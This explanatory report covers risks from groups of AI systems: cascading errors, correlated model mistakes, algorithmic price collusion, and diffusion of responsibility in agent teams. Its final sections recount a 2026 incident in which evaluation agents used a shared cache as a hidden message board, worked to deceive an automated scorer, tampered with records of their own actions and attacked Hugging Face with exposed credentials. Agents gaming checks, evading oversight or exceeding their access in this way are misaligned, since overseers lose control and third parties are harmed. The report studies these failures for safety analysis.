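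In a chain, each agent has only one successor, so R can't exceed 1 and errors accumulate without multiplying. In a team, by contrast, one agent's message may reach several others, which then quote it to each other. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single mistake, an outdated notice about a data source, in teams built with six popular frameworks. With five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on or repeating the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

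Xie and colleagues also fitted a model to the spread of errors in networks of different shapes. It adds something the simple branching model lacks, the possibility that an agent recovers. An error grows at first if

βρ > δ

where β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from a neighbor in one round, δ is the chance that it drops the error again, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected (it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links). In the version that fitted best, β was between 0.37 and 0.92, while δ was never above 0.025. In other words, agents caught the error easily and almost never corrected it on their own. With values like these, a team is over the threshold as soon as its agents send messages back and forth.

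How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks where a central agent directed the rest, a mistake by the central agent reached 100 percent of the team. The same mistake by an ordinary member reached 9.7 percent in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found that an error does much less damage when it reaches one agent than when it reaches the whole team. They gave teams of agents questions that require facts from several documents, and put an error either into the input that all the agents shared or into the input of one agent. Averaged over six kinds of team, an error that only one agent received lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 16 to 27 points when all the agents received it.

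The two results are compatible. Xie and colleagues put their notice in the first agent's instructions, where the other agents probably had little reason to doubt it, and counted the agents that adopted the error. Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, and a team can discuss a false claim and still answer correctly. The comparison by Yu and colleagues somewhat favors the common cause, because it compares an error given to every agent with an error given to only one. Still, it is one of the few direct comparisons of the two mechanisms, and the shared error did several times as much damage.

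### When the thing that spreads is an instruction

A harmful instruction can make an agent do something, rather than just believe something false. Hammond and colleagues recount a 2024 simulation by Gu and colleagues in which harmful instructions spread through routine exchanges among up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, a thousand agents would take 10 steps and a million would take 20. A more recent simulation, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), found very uneven spread. Of the agents affected at least 20 steps or so before the end of a run, which had time to affect others, 43 percent passed nothing on. R, the average number of agents that each affected agent went on to affect, later fell below 1 as fewer unaffected agents remained.

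In both cases, someone had to start the spread deliberately. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, consider how it might start by accident. An agent that rarely thinks of a forbidden shortcut might still continue one that another agent has begun. They tested this with 20 scenarios in which an agent takes over a half-finished task. On normal tasks, the agents took harmful actions 0 to 5 percent of the time. When the task had already taken an unsafe turn, they did so 40 to 95 percent of the time, more often than when the researchers simply asked for the same harmful result.

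The first figure affects how often a cascade starts, and the second affects how far it spreads. A developer who measures only the first could conclude that the agents are safe. But Wu and colleagues used a modified model to write the unsafe histories and inserted them as work in progress, which may be more persuasive than a message from an unfamiliar sender. They also tested only one handover at a time and did not show that a cascade would keep spreading.

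In at least one real incident of this general kind, in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used a shared software cache as a message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident looks like a cascade, but Wu and colleagues point out that nobody has established how the agents first found the board. The agents may have had a hidden channel, had the same clues in their tasks, or discovered the board separately. If they all had the same clues, the start of the incident had a common cause, and blocking messages between agents would not have prevented it.

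### Ten systems and one flaw

Suppose ten banks each use an AI system to detect fraud, and each system fails on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten systems fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰, which is too small to plan for.

Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a source they all share, such as a faulty update to the same underlying model. Call that fraction β (this is a different β from the one in Xie and colleagues' model). The chance of a joint failure is then approximately

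βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ = 0.001 + 0.009¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

All ten systems would fail together about once every three years. An eleventh bank with the same dependence would hardly change this, because the first term doesn't contain n.

In both cases, each bank's system would fail on 1 percent of days, and the average number of failures across the ten banks would be the same. The shared flaw changes only whether the failures happen on the same day, which a bank can't see by looking only at its own system.

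Using different models may not be enough to prevent many systems from failing at once, as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They distinguish failures of one model that many applications use from failures of several models that go wrong in the same way, perhaps because their developers used similar data or designs. Changing supplier protects a bank from the first kind, but not necessarily from the second.

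### How often different models make the same mistake

Different language models quite often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, in which most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests that progress alone won't make failures more independent.

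Some agreement between models is harmless. A misleading question may have one wrong answer that would tempt anyone, including people. But similar results have come from quite different tasks:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the typical range is 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.
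- *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a test of four models on 3,000 facts about writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them, or nearly 6 percent.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. The correlation between the errors of different models was 0.59.

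A standard formula converts such correlations into something more intuitive. If n answers have errors with correlation r, their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.59, thirty answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and even an infinite number would be worth only 1.7. The three forecasting models are worth about 1.2. Consulting all three is therefore only slightly better than consulting one.

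Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated hiring at twenty firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been independent. Part of the gap is legitimate, since firms should agree that some applicants don't fit the job. But if the models share a mistake about someone, applying to more firms won't help that person much.

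### Redundancy, correction and repair

Networks also make systems safer, because links carry corrections as well as errors, a spare system can take over from a broken one, and several systems can vote on an answer. If three systems are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time.

Voting works well against independent faults but does nothing about shared ones. If each system errs 10 percent of the time and a tenth of those errors are common to all the systems, adding voters cannot bring the error rate below 1 percent. Deliberately making the systems different helps, but so far only to a degree. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tests a method in which a model turns software requirements into formal specifications in two different languages, so that its mistakes are less likely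 to coincide. The rate of shared mistakes fell from 10.1 to 5.7 percent on one benchmark, but only from 25.2 to 21.9 percent on another.

Checking is more effective against errors that pass from agent to agent. Xie and colleagues built a layer that breaks messages into separate claims and holds back those that contradict what it has already confirmed. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations and found that teams whose members worked separately and pooled their results unchecked amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. Teams with a coordinator that checked the results still amplified errors, but by a factor of 4.4.

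A checker has two weaknesses. It has to read everyone's work, so it sits in the same central position from which a planted mistake reached the whole team in Xie and colleagues' study. And if it is also a language model, it may share the mistakes it is supposed to catch. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes more generally that when agents exchange and criticize each other's answers, their failures become coupled.

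Repairing faults quickly may matter as much as checking. In the branching model, a system that stays faulty for half as long has roughly half as many chances to pass the fault on. Halving the repair time could therefore lower R from 1.2 to 0.6, and a fault that might have reached 31 percent of the network would reach 2.5 systems on average. Sharing a model helps here, because its developer can fix a flaw in every product that uses it with a single correction.

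A cascade has to be repaired early. In one of the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, a correction at the second step had to undo an average of one round of contaminated work. A correction at the sixth step had to undo 3.9 rounds, because other agents had built on the mistake. By then, correcting the original error is no longer enough, as with the billing function that still returned 30 days for March. Somebody also has to find every system that copied the error.

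## Why systems that are safe alone can do harm together

The cascades and common-cause failures in the previous section all began with a fault, such as a bad code change or an error in a shared model. Groups of AI systems can also do harm when every member works as its developer intended. Developers mostly test systems one at a time, so anyone who approves a group based on those tests is inferring that the group is safe because each system is.

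Systems that pass safety tests alone can still do harm together, for two reasons. First, a tester chooses the inputs, but in a group many of a system's inputs come from other systems, which react to what it does. Second, a test judges one system's output, but some harms depend on several outputs together. For example, a navigation app does no harm by sending one driver through a quiet village. But if the apps of a thousand drivers do so in the same half hour, they cause a traffic jam there, even though each app picked a route that was clear when it checked.

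*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the second problem in an experiment. Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete, and the researchers put a number in each agent's instructions. The nine members of a group got either the same number or nine different ones. Overall, the two conditions used the same 216 sets of instructions and differed only in how the researchers grouped the agents. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when their members shared a number and 7.25 when the numbers differed. In total, the agents made almost the same choices in both conditions, so a tester who looked at each agent separately would have found practically no difference.

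### A market that fell in minutes

On 6 May 2010, simple trading programs reacted to each other and briefly wiped about 9 percent off the Dow Jones share index. None of the programs was anywhere near general intelligence. Staff of two US regulators investigated, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes their findings from that September. The "flash crash" went roughly as follows:

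1. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index, and the company wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.
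2. High-frequency trading programs, which hold contracts only briefly, bought at first and then began to sell as well. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell about 3 percent. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, so the shares fell too.
3. The fast programs then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
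4. All this trading raised the volume, which made the original program sell faster. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, considers it likely that the faster selling pushed the price down further.

Selling a fixed share of the volume is normally cautious, because the program sells little when few people are trading. But volume counts trades, and the same contract can be traded many times without anyone wanting to keep it. The program's rule called for selling about 2,400 more contracts in response to the 27,000 trades in step 3, although the fast programs had taken on only 200.

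A simplified model makes the loop clearer. Suppose other traders exchange B contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands n times within the minute. If it sells x contracts in one minute, it will sell 0.09(B + nx) in the next. Its sales then level off at

0.09B / (1 − 0.09n)

If B is 10,000, sales level off at about 990 contracts a minute when n is 1, about 1,640 when n is 5, and 9,000 when n is 10. When n is 12, they never level off. 0.09n works like R in a cascade, with a threshold at 1. The program's developer sets the 0.09, but n depends on everyone else's programs, so testing the selling program alone could not reveal n.

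At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The pause interrupted the loop, buyers came in at the low price, and the E-mini soon began to recover. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) explains that regulators treated the shortage of buyers for individual shares as a separate crisis. The Dow had fallen by almost 1,000 points but closed only 348 points down.

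The fast programs fit the idea of "safe alone" well, since they traded the same way that afternoon as on the three days before. The selling program fits less well, because a careful reviewer might have objected to a program that would sell $4.1 billion of futures at any price. The cause of the fall is still disputed, and some explanations include deliberate market manipulation. But even if someone did manipulate the market, the programs' reactions to each other made the fall faster.

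### Prices that nobody agreed on

The flash crash lasted less than an hour. Programs with competing owners can also do harm more slowly, and that harm is much easier to miss because each program is doing exactly what its owner wants.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations must report every price change immediately to a public authority. This rule gave the researchers very good data, and it also lets a pricing program see a rival's price change almost at once.

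The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. A summary by two of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, lists the four measures they used: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to changes in the oil price and the local weather. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

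Stations that buy software may also have better managers, who could raise margins without it. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Help from the head office in paying for software makes a station more likely to adopt it, but should have little to do with how good the station's manager is.

On average, adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15 percent. Stations with no local competitor had no such rise. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent. The 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues reported a lower average rise, 9 percent, but a similar rise of 38 percent, or 3.2 cents a litre, for pairs of stations that both adopted. If only one of the pair adopted, margins didn't change. This supports claim 1 because the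 harm appeared only when the programs faced each other.

The likely mechanism is fast matching. After all the stations in an area adopted, a station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of its own. Take two stations that each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents, and so earn €80 an hour (the figures are invented). One of them cuts its price by a cent. It sells 1,500 litres an hour and earns €105 until the other matches the cut, and then both earn €70. Over a ten-hour day:

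| Rival matches the cut after | Earnings with the cut | Earnings without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | €875 | €800 |
| 3 hours | €805 | €800 |
| No delay | €700 | €800 |

A price cut is profitable only if the rival takes about three hours or more to notice. When both sides use fast software, neither has a reason to compete on price, even though matching a competitor's price is ordinary business and usually looks good for drivers. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after stations adopted the software, which suggests that the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the companies. They also can't tell whether neighboring stations used the same program or different ones.

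In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language model agents set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each was told in plain language to maximize long-term profit. The instructions didn't suggest collusion, the agents couldn't exchange messages, and neither was told that its rival was a computer program. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and a later version of the experiment with GPT-5.2 had similar results.

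Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects. Instructions that repeated the emphasis on long-term profit led to profits close to a monopolist's. A version that mentioned selling more by lowering the price led to lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also rewound some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so worry about price wars seems to be partly why the agents priced high.

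*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) made collusion harder by using four firms instead of two. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximized joint profit was 2.05. If every firm charged 2.05, one could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50, which would reduce each rival's profit to 0.08. Four copies of a small Claude model still captured 79 percent of the possible gain from collusion, and four of a small Gemini model captured 72 percent. DeepSeek captured 24 percent. GPT captured none, but only because its prices rose so high that customers left. These were the providers' cheapest models with reasoning at its lowest setting, so larger models might behave differently.

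### Restraint that others do not share

Competition can also penalize an agent for being careful. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) gives the example of a fleet of 100 fishing boats that receives a radio warning of whales nearby. Ninety boats turn back, while the other ten carry on and come home with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. They use "unruly swarms" to mean populations of agents whose interactions produce behavior that remains unpredictable even when each agent has been aligned separately.

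The share of careful boats could fall even if no captain ever changes their mind. Suppose boats that ignore warnings earn enough that their ratio to careful boats doubles every season. If they start at 10 percent of the fleet, the ratio rises from 1:9 to 16:9 in four seasons, and 64 percent of the fleet then ignores warnings. A fine that made ignoring warnings less profitable than turning back would reverse the trend with the same captains.

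That story applies to AI agents only if something selects among them. An agent won't become reckless because a rival made money, unless its developer retrains it. But its owner might switch to a less careful product, which has the same effect on the population of agents. Bariach and Law point out that laws and reputations restrain such pressure among people, while agents have few equivalents so far. The fleet is a thought experiment, and the essay's argument depends on how plausible it is that careful agents will lose business.

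Some agents will also have owners who want to do harm. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that such people can misuse models in combination even if each one is safe.

### When safety is nobody's job

In the petrol station and fishing fleet examples, the harm arises because the owners compete. But a team of identical agents with one owner and one goal can also be less safe than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on tasks where safety and business goals conflict.

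In the main task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case is fatal. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Nobody can meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program would have to treat at least 27, and the average cost would be at least

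(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money. In one setup, a single agent built the whole program. In the other, a project manager split the work among a team of eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

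The pattern differed in a second task, in which the agents built a program that recommends news articles and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A developer could not have predicted a model's gap on one task from its gap on the other, or either gap from how the model behaved alone.

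Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed patients. Some said that was another agent's job or argued that the problem didn't matter. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing statistically accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis program, but only 16 percent on the news program.

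The researchers tried several remedies. The table gives each remedy's gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models. Safety here means the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
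| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with both specification and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The most reliable remedy was having both a safety lead and a written specification. The safety lead was one of the coders, whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change anyone's code. The group chat helped inconsistently. On the sepsis task, it raised the score of Mythos Preview teams by 54 points but didn't raise the score of Opus 4.6 teams. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

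Opus 4.1 showed a similar result in another test, in which agents wrote consulting proposals. Its teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but with an independent ethics lead they wrote more ethical ones. All of these results come from Claude models, and from tasks in which the researchers made the conflict between goals unavoidable. Teams that aren't forced to choose between goals might be no less ethical than a single agent.

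### One agent each or one for everyone

A safety lead needs someone with the power to appoint one. When agents belong to different people, there may be no such person. This is the situation that Paliskara and colleagues simulated, in 77 scenarios, when they found that groups did worse with one agent per user than with one agent for everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, when the agents in a team could send each other messages:

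| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent each | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| A software release deadline | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups of people shared a food order or a holiday booking, and one member had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent met the request about twice as often.

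The reasons differed between settings. With the shared budget, a smaller share of agents acted as teams grew. In teams of four, 66 percent of Sonnet 5 agents acted at some point, but in teams of sixteen only 10 percent did. With the shared orders, the problem was timing. The special request almost always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view when it ordered only 47 to 67 percent of the time. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had all the facts and still gave urgent patients a later day because they were reluctant to move someone's routine appointment. Agents that could not message each other did better there, succeeding in 81.0 percent of cases, compared with 69.5 percent for agents that could.

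Each problem had a different fix. Stricter instructions about same-day bookings raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams at the clinic from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, which was better than the single agent. For the shared budget, groups of four and eight beat the single agent when a lead agent was added to rank jobs by value. For the shared order, letting only a lead place it was no better than a retry. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 percent for a retry.

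The single agent had an advantage in these tests because it started with everyone's requests. Many people also wouldn't want to share an agent with a competitor. Even so, the fixes depended on someone who could change the instructions or the platform for everybody. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) asks whether a person harmed by the combined result of many owners' agents can reach anyone with the authority to put it right. It's hard to say who that would be for German drivers who pay a few cents more per litre.

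### Do safer members make a safer group?

One objection is that safer members still make a safer group on average. Bariach and Law accept this, and it is probably true. A comment on the forum post *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* makes the objection more bluntly, arguing that each agent in the Hugging Face attack put the goal ahead of the law, so no group dynamic is needed to explain what happened. If that is right, the way to prevent such attacks is to build better agents.

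The studies support the reply only in part. Better models often made better teams. At the clinic, when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 teams 45 percent. But organization could matter as much as the choice of model. With the shared budget, a team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, slightly less than the 32 percent that one Sonnet 5 agent got alone.

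In Srinivasan and colleagues' data on the sepsis task, the choice of model explained 5 percent of the variation in safety between runs, and how the agents were arranged explained another 16 percent. On the news task, the model explained 24 percent and the arrangement 6 percent. So choosing a safer model can be more effective than rearranging the agents on one task and much less effective on another.

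It's also not always clear which agent is safer. Developers train agents to stay within their instructions because an agent that rewrites other people's work unasked can do a lot of damage. In the sepsis teams, agents that stayed within their instructions left a dangerous program unrepaired. Paliskara and colleagues found something similar with the shared budget. Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, while GPT and Qwen agents did so about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, even though most people would call Opus 5 the better behaved.

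A group of systems can be more or less safe than the average of its members. Lee tested every pairing of models in markets where two firms used one model and two used another. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the midpoint between the markets that used only one of the two models. Markets that included Claude, which lowered its prices when its rivals did, were less collusive than that midpoint. Two GPT firms were enough to stop prices from ever settling, whichever model the other two used.

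## Can a group of AI systems act as one agent?

German pricing programs raised drivers' fuel bills without any joint plan, because each one matched its rivals' prices. A group of AI systems with goals of its own would be a different kind of danger, because it could look for ways around an obstacle and recover when part of a plan failed, as a single capable agent does.

A collective has group agency if its own goals and plans best explain its behavior. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that people already talk this way when they say a country wants something. The paper raises the possibility that several simple AI systems could accidentally form a "super-agent" with abilities and goals that no member has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives fully automated corporations as an example of group agents and treats copies of a single agent as an extreme case of coordination.

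### What distinguishes a group agent from a crowd

Coordinated behavior isn't enough for group agency. When hail starts to fall, hundreds of drivers slow down at the same moment, but each is reacting to the hail. In a drone light show, hundreds of drones form a picture, but one computer steers them all by radio. A company differs from both, as becomes clear if someone blocks communication between the members or removes the one in charge:

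| | Communication blocked | Leading member removed |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in hail | They still slow down | They still slow down |
| Drones in a light show | The picture falls apart | The picture falls apart |
| A well-run company | Work soon breaks down | Someone else takes over |

Four more specific tests help with real cases:

1. The group's goals outlast its members, so a project continues after the agent that began it has stopped.
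2. Members divide the labor according to what the group needs.
3. Members bear costs for the group, even when the benefit goes to others.
4. The group notices when a joint plan is failing and corrects it.

A group can pass any of these to a degree, and passing one proves little. Agents can combine their work without knowing that other agents are there. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a place to store notes, which the instructions presented as the agent's own. Two of the agents had halves of the same problem. In one run, one could work out that the digits of 861298 add up to 34, and the other that the digits of 659838 add up to 39. Both had to report the product, 1,326. When all four agents actually shared one store, both members of the pair gave the right answer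 in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol. With private stores, the pair never both gave the right answer.

The result depended heavily on an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. When the researchers removed it, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1. The agents had looked at the store once, found it empty, and not looked again. The pair shared their labor, and the connection was essential, but this doesn't show that either agent meant to communicate.

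*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to measure how far a group is an integrated unit rather than a loose collection. The method looks for "synergy", a pattern in the whole that isn't visible in the parts. For example, if two agents keep changing the numbers they choose but the total is always 10, the pattern isn't visible in either agent's choices alone. This kind of measure can detect that actions fit together, but not what the group is trying to achieve, if anything.

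### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of AI agents organizing themselves is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied a longer technical report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

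In May, while OpenAI was training a research model, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it in a shared service from which agents installed software. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and write their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on June 27 led staff to agents using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its evaluations on July 7.

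The evaluation was ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent must retrieve hidden data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. Some of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

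On the evening of July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same software service, so it left a request for help where they could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents worked out the correct flags within hours, without solving their tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they started several large projects to deceive it. Some of these projects involved tampering with the records of their own actions.

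About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent the second agent its notes so it could take over the research. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some recipients passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found 9 that had received work that originated with the second agent.

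The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The agents were mainly looking for data on the site that would show how the scorer worked. The next morning the same agent extracted data from one of the company's servers, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a server and became one of the main coordinators, while PHASEONE10841's successor had only a minor role. About 700 agents took part. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

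At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13, but agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluations, and the next day OpenAI connected them to the attack.

### How the agents did on the four tests

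The group's goals outlasted individual members, at least for a few days. PHASEONE10841's successor continued its research, and some agents arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended, when it could no longer help them. The attack slowed after the coordinators stopped, which suggests that it depended on them, but many other agents stopped at the same moment, which could also explain the slowdown. Another agent took on a coordinating role on July 13. Later, a new set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted some of its conventions.

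Division of labor is the easiest test for the group to pass. Some agents searched for credentials, others looked for security flaws, and a few mostly assigned work. They also developed rules for sharing resources, under which an agent could veto a plan or ask others to wait. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file had stopped responding and the file was gone. Another agent announced a countdown, received no veto, and uploaded its own copy. When the first agent returned, it thanked the other for taking over.

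No single controller ran all this. The successor's share of assignments fell from perhaps 20 percent on July 9 to about 5 percent two days later, as other coordinators became active. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) describes the resulting order as both horizontal and vertical, which fits a group that had leaders but did not depend on any one of them.

Agents also put their own tasks at risk for the group. The successor made some agents recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay. Another urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent seems to have decided to go ahead.

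Agents often gave up little by making these sacrifices, because many believed the scorer would fail them anyway for having already seen the correct flag. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1 percent chance of passing, and that an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The group would gain three expected passes and lose 0.01. An agent that cared only about its own score would still refuse, so the small loss doesn't fully explain why agents agreed. Training may be part of the reason, since OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents. Some agents also put their own task first. The agent that had proposed one of the riskier projects abandoned its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk too high for the likely benefit.

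The group was good at correcting small mistakes. When one agent ran a test that might crash its own machine and never reported back, others concluded the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them posted keys. But the rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, heard none and proceeded. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

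The group never corrected its biggest mistake. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents had obtained the flags, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI notes that the whole effort did not raise their scores.

Some projects on the board therefore looked much like the work of one agent. But the board as a whole was more like a research field, whose members share methods, compete for equipment and can all hold the same false belief for years.

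### What the connection added

METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. One reason is a network effect. A lone agent can't learn from an experiment that ends its own run, but other agents in a group can.

How much the coordination helped overall is much less clear. METR says that it's difficult to determine how much of it advanced the agents' goals and how much distracted them, and the agents had found no general way past the scorer by July 13. The investigation also had serious limits:

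- The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited them to seven questions and to events between June 26 and July 13, and could remove non-public information from their report.
- They could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack.
- They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most or all of the remaining 5 percent.

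METR warns that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. This matters because the case for group agency depends on how coordinated it was.

A lone agent might have managed a smaller attack. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the intrusion to one agent, and in May an agent looking for a file had already used someone's exposed Hugging Face credentials without being told to. So connecting the agents probably did more to make the attack larger and faster than to make an attack possible.

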